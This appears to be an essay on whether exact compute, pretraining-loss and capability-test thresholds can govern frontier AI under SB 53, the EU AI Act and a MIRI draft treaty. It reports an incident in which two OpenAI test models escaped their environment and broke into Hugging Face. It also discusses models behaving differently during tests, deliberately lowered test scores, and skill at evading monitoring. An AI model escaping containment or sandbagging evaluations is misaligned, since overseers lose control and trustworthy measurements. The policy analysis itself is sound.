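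The disclosure is limited as evidence because McCandlish gave no figure for any particular model, nobody outside Anthropic has checked the claim, and the company gains from a reputation for efficient training. But the admission invites stricter regulation of Anthropic's products, and a false statement would be risky because regulators can question the company.

The compute total could also depend on the method of counting. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that one of the smaller Claude models may partly be a distillation of a larger one. If so, and if Anthropic left the larger model out of its figure, the EU's method would give a higher total.

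DeepSeek's V3, a near-frontier model, had already shown the same weakness two years earlier. Training it took about a thirtieth of the compute later set as California's cut-off, and a third of the EU's. DeepSeek had a strong reason to economise because of American chip controls, but almost no reason to do so because of the legal cut-offs, since SB 53 did not exist and the EU's rules for such models did not yet apply.

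A compute cut-off also treats efficient and wasteful developers differently. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, one with 5 × 10^25 operations and the other with 2 × 10^26. SB 53 covers only the second company, although the first has shown it could build a much stronger model with the second's compute.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. McCandlish said the incident fell outside regulation because regulation relied on the 10^26 line alone. If that is right, it is the clearest case so far of an exact cut-off in an AI law failing to cover something it should have.

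The compute line may not be the whole explanation, though. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the break-in fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The company then asked that the law cover models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In Constantin's account, OpenAI made no request about the compute line.

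SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident supports that reading. Most of it concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. A break-in that exposed data might not have counted even if the models had taken 10^27 operations to train. California may well need a lower compute threshold, but lowering it might not have brought this incident under the law. McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so he was presumably relying on someone else's account of how large OpenAI's models were.

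*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The EU has a lower compute cut-off than California and wider powers to demand information, and either could explain the difference.

California's own review, which the state published in November, recommends much more than a new number: minimum standards for all AI companies, a power to order emergency shutdowns and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". That is a press release and not a legal definition, but if a law used the phrase, a company could exploit its vagueness by having one employee approve each design and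 saying that the process had human input.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, before it began asking for 10^25.

On 17 October the venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that set that line, and said Anthropic had written it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

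He might worry because a well-funded start-up can afford a training run of 10^25 operations. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 chip needs about 7 million hours to perform that many. If a chip costs 2 dollars an hour to rent, the run costs about 14 million dollars, compared with 140 million for 10^26 operations. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the smaller run would cost about 2.4 million after five years, and many more companies could afford it.

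Anthropic seems not to have answered Sacks directly. The closest to a reply is McCandlish's statement seven weeks later that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. His statement answers the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its competitors, but not the complaint about start-ups, which would spend a larger share of their income on compliance. Anthropic already publishes safety plans and test results, so the extra work would cost it little.

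A revenue test addresses that complaint better. Cheaper chips push more small companies over a fixed compute line every year, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. No single number can solve both problems. With a revenue test, lawmakers can lower the compute line as dangerous models come to need less compute and still spare small companies most of the work. Anthropic's proposal, as McCandlish describes it, is limited to large developers.

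Revenue is also an imperfect proxy. Safe Superintelligence, which a former OpenAI chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. A company like that could train a very large model and still have no revenue. A test based on spending, like the one New York's legislators originally proposed, would cover it.

California may soon lower the compute threshold in SB 53 to 10^25. On 7 December, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would make this change and place outside evaluators in the companies, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly supports the bill, says that its meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier labs. A second bill, SB 27, would limit the share of their computing power that these labs can use for AI research and let the government change the limits over time.

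If AB 1 passes in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, a year and a half after Anthropic first asked for the change. Congress could also stop it. A draft federal law would override state rules on developing AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

Lowering the compute cut-off once would not solve the problem for long. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a tenfold reduction in the cut-off would make up for about two years of progress. Removing the attorney general's power to update SB 53's definitions probably made the bill easier to pass, but it also means that fixing those definitions will take much longer.

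### Has any developer stayed under a line on purpose?

There is no public evidence that any developer has kept a model below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to escape a law. Technical progress seems to explain the Claude models' lower compute. A company training models to avoid SB 53 would have good reason to go as close to 10^26 as possible, since extra operations below that threshold add no legal obligations. Anthropic says that in many cases its models used "considerably less", in a passage that backslashN quotes from Kaplan's article. Every developer also has a commercial reason to save compute, regardless of the law. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to campaign for a threshold ten times lower.

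This evidence is weaker than the studies of French firms or Japanese cars, because AI developers keep most training figures secret. A developer could have stopped training at 0.95 × 10^26 operations on its lawyers' advice without anyone outside the company knowing.

Companies have also had little incentive to game the cut-offs. Under SB 53, crossing the compute line triggers reports and disclosures that the largest companies mostly produced already, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. No sensible company would make its best product worse to avoid that. The lack of gaming so far therefore supports using compute lines to trigger reports, but it is almost no evidence of what would happen if they triggered a ban.

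Gaming and technical progress need different remedies. Drafters can reduce gaming by closing loopholes, as the Commission did with distillation. Closing loopholes could not have prevented the problem with the 10^26 threshold, because Anthropic's models would still have fallen below it. Fixing that problem requires changing the threshold or examining the models themselves.

### Agreements that rely on words

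The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that may influence its surroundings.

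This definition is broad but not especially vague about frontier models. It clearly covers Claude and GPT-6, though people could argue about whether it covers a simple program that predicts tomorrow's sales from last year's. The duties are vague, since governments must take measures "as appropriate" to the risks. The treaty also leaves out national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Such a wide definition is workable because governments may have to do almost nothing about harmless systems. A treaty that stopped companies from training certain models would need a narrower definition.

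The convention needed five ratifications to take effect and did not have them by the end of 2025, so its definition has hardly been tested. If governments disagree about what is "appropriate", they will be able to discuss it at a conference of the parties, but there will be no court to settle the dispute.

The understanding that the United States and China reached at Shenzhen is vaguer still. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the promise on military AI required humans always to be involved in decisions, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Outsiders cannot tell whether a person must approve each strike or need only switch the system on. The "guardrails" that the two presidents also discussed have no public definition.

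No one has accused either government of breaking these promises, but these are only weeks old, and an accusation would be hard to make without a text. The promises are not yet evidence that vague wording causes agreements to fail.

Joe Biden and Xi did slightly better in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise also had no number and no inspectors, but both governments published it, and it concerns one decision that each already reserves for its leaders. An official in Beijing or Washington can quote it back to the other side, which neither can do with the promise from Shenzhen.

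## Tests of the yardsticks: can capability be measured well enough for an exact line

A limit on how capable an AI model may be needs a yardstick, unlike a promise that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, where both governments know what such a decision is. The three serious candidates are training compute, pretraining loss and scores on capability tests. An exact line can work only if inspectors can measure the chosen quantity accurately and compare it between developers, and if it tracks how dangerous a model is.

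### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of the three to measure and compare. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, and the two standard methods gave figures within about a fifth of each other for DeepSeek's V3. An arithmetic operation is much the same in any country, so negotiators can compare totals directly once they have agreed on what to count.

But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of the rate. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, or falling 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the yearly fall was about fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues, also in 2025, estimated about threefold from the prices of open models (models that anyone can download),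 after dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

The close agreement may be partly luck. Prices mostly reflect the cost of running a finished model, whereas Epoch AI estimated the cost of training one. A technique that makes models cheaper to run does not necessarily make the next one cheaper to train.

If the yearly fall is $r$-fold, an ability that takes $C_0$ operations today will take

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^{t}}$$

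operations after $t$ years. For an ability that takes 10^26 operations today, the three estimates give these figures:

| Years from now | 2.8-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^22 |

A treaty could lower its cut-off automatically every year to keep up with progress. The drafters would probably choose a slightly wrong rate, but that would do much less harm than leaving the cut-off fixed. After five years, the highest and lowest rates in the table give cut-offs that differ by a factor of about 6. A cut-off still at 10^26 would by then be at least 180 times too high, if the dangerous level of ability had not changed.

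All three estimates describe progress up to 2025, and methods have probably improved faster since then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, suggested in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If better training methods also arrived twice as fast, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude also suggests this. A schedule based on the old rates would therefore probably fall too slowly, and someone would have to keep checking it against new models.

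### Pretraining loss and the case for it

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, so it reflects improvements in pretraining methods that a compute total misses. Developers measure it on text kept out of the training data, because a model could memorise text it has seen.

A loss of $L$ means that the model typically (as a geometric mean) gave the right token a probability of $e^{-L}$. On text from OpenAI's own code, Pachocki reported a loss of about 0.99 (a probability of 37%) for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 (47%) when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. The difference between an early chatbot and a system that does new mathematics was thus ten percentage points in predicting the next token, so a limit on loss would have to be accurate to the second or third decimal place.

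Davidmanheim quotes the central passage of Pachocki's argument. Pachocki thinks that surprising new capabilities mostly come from better compression. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%. He says he doesn't know what they will be, and that there may be nobody testing for them today. The best argument for measuring loss is that a capability test can only detect abilities that someone has thought to test. Before labs cross the first of his common limits, Pachocki would want them to have something like a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

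Some experimental evidence supports this. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a particular value. A treaty drafter would hope for this pattern, but the models all had the same design, learned from the same collection of text and split it into tokens in the same way, while rival labs differ in all three.

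Even if such a value exists for the dangerous abilities, nobody knows what it is. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A limit at 0.70 would be a guess about where the danger starts, just as the limit of 10^26 operations was.

### What the published losses show

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models, and two straight lines fit them fairly well. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and METR's range is about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*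 (2026).

How urgent a limit looks depends heavily on the choice of trend. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. OpenAI would reach Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 about five or six months later at the recent pace, or around three years later at the earlier pace.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the break came from OpenAI catching up, rather than from AI speeding up its own development. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, in a model released in March 2026. The slow early trend fits this explanation, since OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic had kept improving before then. This is also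 consistent with OpenAI catching up.

Some of the break could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its series may not correct for the change. So the figures are somewhat uncertain even when one company measures its own models on one text.

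Loss has been a poor guide to what OpenAI's finished models can do. A treaty body that tracked only loss would have seen almost no change between early 2023 and late 2025. Over that period, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's composite of many tests, rose about 26 points, from about 126 for GPT-4 to about 152 for GPT-5.2, according to the table published with Epoch AI's study of the recent speed-up. GPT-4 had scored only about 7 points higher than GPT-3.5.

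In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to drop quickly, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching change in trend. Three METR researchers suggest an explanation in a rough research note, which Techkoll summarises. Models may differ not only in raw prediction but also in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning before an answer. OpenAI may have improved that skill first and raw prediction later, which would be why the capability indexes rose steadily throughout. This hypothesis would explain both mismatches.

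### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan first objects that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the right token | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
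| o3 | about 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the stronger o3. Any limit that stopped o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5. To stop o3 and still allow GPT-4o, the drafters would have had to put the limit between 0.902 and 0.904, a gap too narrow to rely on when the test text is small. No limit could have separated o1 from GPT-4o at these figures. Anthropic also found that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

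The example shows that the ranking can be wrong even within one company, on one text and with one way of counting. Nobody is proposing a limit at 0.88 now, though, and Pachocki wants to combine loss with other measurements.

Comparing different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim's objection, that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens than OpenAI does, has a simple remedy, which is to average over characters instead of tokens:

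$$L_{\text{per character}} = L \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of characters}}$$

Two companies' models can predict a text equally well but look far apart on loss per token if they split the text into different numbers of tokens. On a text of 10,000 characters, a model that uses 2,500 tokens with a loss of 0.80 per token and one that uses 4,000 tokens with a loss of 0.50 per token both have a loss of 0.20 per character. Several OpenAI staff replied to Davidmanheim that adjusting for this was easy, and they were right. But his complaint was partly about bargaining. When one company proposes a rule in units that favor it, its rivals have to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair.

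The text used to measure loss is a bigger obstacle. Kaplan notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) that each lab measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. To create a common text, a neutral body would have to collect material that no lab had trained on, keep it secret and replace it regularly. The labs would also have to let that body run their raw models, which are among their most valuable secrets.

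The parties might at least agree fairly easily on what kind of text to use. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured 19 open models on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The results for the three mixtures correlated strongly, and his main finding was nearly the same whichever he used. Individual datasets agreed less well, so a treaty should use several.

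### Gaming a limit on loss

A developer that wants to stay within a loss limit has to make its model look worse, which is usually easier than making it look better. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a lab could raise its model's loss by adjusting how it trains, while giving up almost none of the model's real ability. For instance, it could leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards through reinforcement learning.

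Cruder tricks would also work if nobody looked for them. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. A milder version shows how little a cheat would have to change. Suppose a developer trains its model to give a probability of one in a million to the right token in just one place out of every hundred. Each of those tokens adds about 13.8 to the total (the negative natural logarithm of one in a million), where a typical one adds about 0.8. The average loss rises by

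$$0.01 \times (13.8 - 0.8) = 0.13$$

which would undo about ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman calls loss very easy to game. Davidmanheim replies that it is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages the result on a known text. A neutral tester with a secret text could probably catch crude sabotage, because it would stand out if an otherwise good model rated a few tokens as wildly improbable. It would be much harder to condemn a lab for leaving code out of pretraining, since a lab can have honest reasons for its mix of training data.

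Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model's behaviour drift from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss could make models more dangerous at a given level of ability. But according to oaoage, he describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

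Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on loss would slow AI progress. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores among his 19 models. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress without any improvement in loss was therefore 52% as fast as overall progress, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

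On these figures, a limit on loss would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. GPT-4.5 and o3 are about 10 points apart on Epoch AI's public index, and labs could cover that distance in about 17 months without improving their loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading labs' closed models. The real slowdown would probably be smaller than his estimate, because his models come from a period when nobody had a legal reason to move effort out of pretraining. Labs could also use the wait to develop better training methods, as Lorica notes in his summary of Anthropic's position, and then make a larger jump when the limit was lifted.

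### Capability tests and their errors

Testers examine the finished model, so capability tests pick up the gains from reinforcement learning. But it is hard to turn the results into one number accurate enough to decide a case.

Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests with a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out a version of the method. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

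$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $a_j = 1$, a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right half the time, and a model one unit above it gets it right 73% of the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

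The published scores come with intervals, which show what an exact line on this index could and couldn't decide:

| Model | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 137.2 | 131.4 to 139.3 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |

o3 scores clearly above GPT-4.5 on the index, so the loss ranking was wrong. A cut-off at 145 would cover GPT-5.2 and exempt GPT-4.5 with little room for argument, but o3 could fall on either side. These intervals are 5 to 8 points wide, and the best score on the index has been rising by about 17 points a year, so the uncertainty equals about four to six months of progress.

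A treaty would also have to specify whose index it used. Anthropic runs its own version, with hundreds of mostly internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones, according to a notes page titled *Epoch AI*. o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version and 146.8 on Epoch AI's. It would therefore exceed a cut-off of 148 only on Anthropic's index, even though the two indexes share a method and have almost the same scores for o1 and GPT-4.5.

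Tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. When MMLU, a widely used exam, came out in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A treaty with a cut-off at 95% on that exam would never have covered any model. If the drafters replace the exam, they have to work out what score on the new one corresponds to the old limit, and the parties could dispute the answer.

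### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is a "time horizon" rather than an exam score. It is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. People find a limit of "20 hours" easier to understand than one of 145 points, which is an advantage in a treaty.

METR's time-horizon measure is not very accurate at the frontier. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This estimate can't establish whether the model is above or below a cut-off of 20 hours. The 16-hour figure is below the cut-off, but it is only a minimum, and most of the interval is above 20 hours.

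The upper end of that interval is about six and a half times the lower end. METR's original data showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America, so the uncertainty about this one model spans nearly eleven months of progress at that rate. If future estimates were equally rough, inspectors who wanted to be fairly sure of catching every model with a true horizon of 20 hours would have to treat any estimate above about 6 hours as over the line, and they would also catch many models with true horizons well below 20 hours.

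More testing should narrow the interval, but only if the testers have tasks long enough to challenge the model. If a model completes almost every task, testers learn only that its limit is somewhere beyond them. They also need to know how long each new task takes people, which is slow and expensive to measure when the task lasts a week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and estimated how long people would need for them. They conclude that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". This is awkward for a treaty, because the yardstick gets less accurate as models become more worrying.

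Measured capability also depends on the choice of tasks. In the same update, METR tested work that requires judgement. It asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A horizon based on programming tasks would make the same models look far more capable. Epoch AI found a similar split in April 2026, with a speed-up in three of its four measures of progress. The fourth uses unusual programming problems and allows only five attempts, with no outside tools. It also covers a shorter period, so a speed-up would be harder to detect.

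### Scoring rules

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and report different scores if they have different rules for what counts as a success. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any question on an exam correctly, and each try is independent. If the tester asks every question once, the model will score about 97%. If the tester asks every question five times and counts only those the model gets right every time, it will score about 86%. A 90% cut-off would therefore cover the model only under the first rule.

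Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The consistent score is the relevant one if the worry is that a company will put a model in charge of a power station. A hacker who can keep trying, however, needs only one success, and a model that breaks into a given system on 20% of attempts has about an 89% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts. The drafters therefore have to decide what danger they are guarding against before they can choose a scoring rule.

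Automatic scoring can also overstate capability. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of software fixes by recent AI agents that had passed a popular programming benchmark's automatic tests. The people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of them. Human graders would give a more realistic score, but they would also bring back the individual judgement that an exact cut-off was supposed to remove, and graders from rival countries might disagree in predictable ways.

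The result also depends on how much computing the testers use. A model generally does better when it can write more reasoning or make more attempts, so the treaty would have to set a limit. A customer could later pay for ten times as much computing on the same model and get abilities that the official test had not found. If the treaty set no limit, the result would depend on how much computing each testing body could afford.

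All this gives a developer that wants a low score many ways to get one. It could train a model to do badly on certain kinds of task, or supply it without the software tools that make it effective. Models may also behave differently during tests. Under a limit on compute, inspectors can check the developer's figure against electricity use and chip records. They have no such independent records for checking a low test score, so their best defence is to run the tests themselves, with enough time, money and access to bring out what the model can do.

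### More than one yardstick

Since the yardsticks fail in different ways, a treaty could combine them, as both Pachocki and Kaplan want in some form. Which models it covers would then depend on how the drafters combine the limits. Suppose the limits are 0.88 on loss and 145 on Anthropic's capability index. If crossing either limit is enough, the treaty covers both GPT-4.5 and o3, but if a model has to cross both, the treaty covers neither, because GPT-4.5 is below 145 on the index and o3 has a loss above 0.88.

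The "either" version is harder to game because a developer has to get past both measurements. If each one misses 20% of dangerous models and the misses are unrelated, the two together miss only 4%. The misses may well be related, though, because a developer determined to escape one limit will also try to escape the other. Using both measurements also increases false alarms. If each wrongly catches 5% of harmless models, the pair catches nearly 10%.

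Kaplan suggests tracking three things besides loss: the overall ability of the finished model, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two probably track the danger more closely than any of the yardsticks above, but they look harder to express as a number that rival labs would accept. Skill at evasion depends on the monitor, and an estimate of the speed-up depends on how fast research would have gone without AI.

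The yardsticks also become available at different times. Inspectors can check a compute estimate before training begins and loss during pretraining. By the time they have test scores, the developer already has the system that the treaty was meant to prevent, and someone could steal it or use it in secret. Kaplan says loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss would make a poor limit, but inspectors who had the figure during training could demand more tests before the developer went any further.

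## What treaty drafters and surveyed experts propose

People who draft AI treaties have to choose a measure even though every candidate has faults. The most exact draft so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses training compute. It contains a full legal text for a coalition led by the United States and China, with a commentary on each article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

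### The numbers in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, a developer's duties depend on the size of the training run:

- Governments must ban runs above 10^24 operations.
- For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must declare it in advance and show inspectors the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing before it starts.
- Runs below 10^22 need no permission.

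A separate cap of 10^23 applies to post-training, which is any training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. It also covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. People could keep using those older models, however large.

The draft defines superintelligence much less exactly, as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test a model for that, so Scher and colleagues add a presumption that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the numerical limits determine whether the rules apply, much as the 10^25 threshold does under the EU's AI Act.

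MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the team would rather limit capability directly. The team settled on compute for much the same reasons as Pistillo and colleagues, since a capability test might come too late to contain a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The precedent is awkward because the superpowers argued over compliance with that limit for more than a decade.

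MIRI admits that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and calls its own limit a gamble. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It therefore set the ban threshold below the training compute of the best models of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and MIRI didn't consider even the larger frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense. A training run of 10^24 operations would have cost around a million dollars.

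The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post expected resistance to such a low threshold, but thought politicians had based the existing ones on what was feasible rather than on safety analysis. That seems fair for the American threshold, which began as a stopgap.

The margin has already shrunk. MIRI assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and thought the real rate might be much faster. At the threefold rate, training with 10^24 operations in December 2026 achieves roughly what required 9 × 10^24 in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24. A model trained up to the proposed limit today would therefore probably be stronger than V3, which the limit was meant to exclude.

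Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, to stop the margin shrinking further once the treaty is in force. They worry about sudden jumps as much as steady progress. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result about sevenfold in one step. They have to define the banned research in words, as work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and a division of the treaty's technical body would decide what that means. The draft's numerical limits stay safe only while the research ban works, so even the most exact draft available depends on a vague clause.

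### How long would a hidden cluster need?

The draft requires any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Groups of 16 or fewer can stay unmonitored, and MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach the amount of training compute that the draft bans.

An H100's rated speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If the chips achieve a share $u$ of that speed, the time in days is

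$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times u \times 86{,}400}$$

With $u = 1$ this comes to 731 days, so MIRI's figure looks as if it assumes that the chips run flat out. The commentary on the draft reaches the same figure differently. It assumes 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, and 50% of the rated speed. The two factors cancel out. At 40% use, a more typical figure, the cluster needs longer:

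| Assumption | Days to reach 10^22 | Days to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, 50% of rated speed (MIRI) | 7.3 | 731 |
| 8-bit numbers, 40% | 9.1 | 914 |
| 16-bit numbers, 40% | 18 | 1,829 |

MIRI's estimate is therefore cautious, and a single small cluster would probably need between two and a half and five years. A cheat could finish sooner with more chips. Ten hidden clusters of 16 chips, working together at MIRI's assumed speed, would take 73 days if the training method tolerated slow connections between them. This would be a clear breach, because the draft treats chips that work together as one cluster. But MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably detect clusters that small.

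Another LessWrong commenter thinks superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 operations, or about 27 hours on one H100. The figure is a guess, but MIRI can't rule it out, and no inspection agency could enforce a limit that low.

### Loopholes and changes

Scher and colleagues anticipated several ways of gaming the count. A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers may not count two operations as one 16-bit operation. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as training. Owners may not split up a cluster or move chips between sites to escape monitoring.

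The MIRI draft seems to leave a gap for distillation. It defines a training run as the process that adjusts a model's parameters, which does not obviously include the operations an older model uses to write the training data. Since the largest old models stay legal, a lab could train a small new model on their output and make it far more capable than its compute total suggests. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate training data. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to notice the distillation in the training data and refuse permission, which they could do only for runs above 10^22 operations.

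If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a compute threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. This process is much faster than ratifying a new treaty. However, a deadlock favours whichever government wants the weaker rule, because a fixed compute limit allows more capable systems each year as methods improve. The drafters could reverse this by having the limit fall on a schedule unless both governments voted to stop it.

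The technical body can also allow larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, though either government can veto these exceptions too. They would spare useful products but invite gaming, as Japan's easier targets for heavier cars did.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

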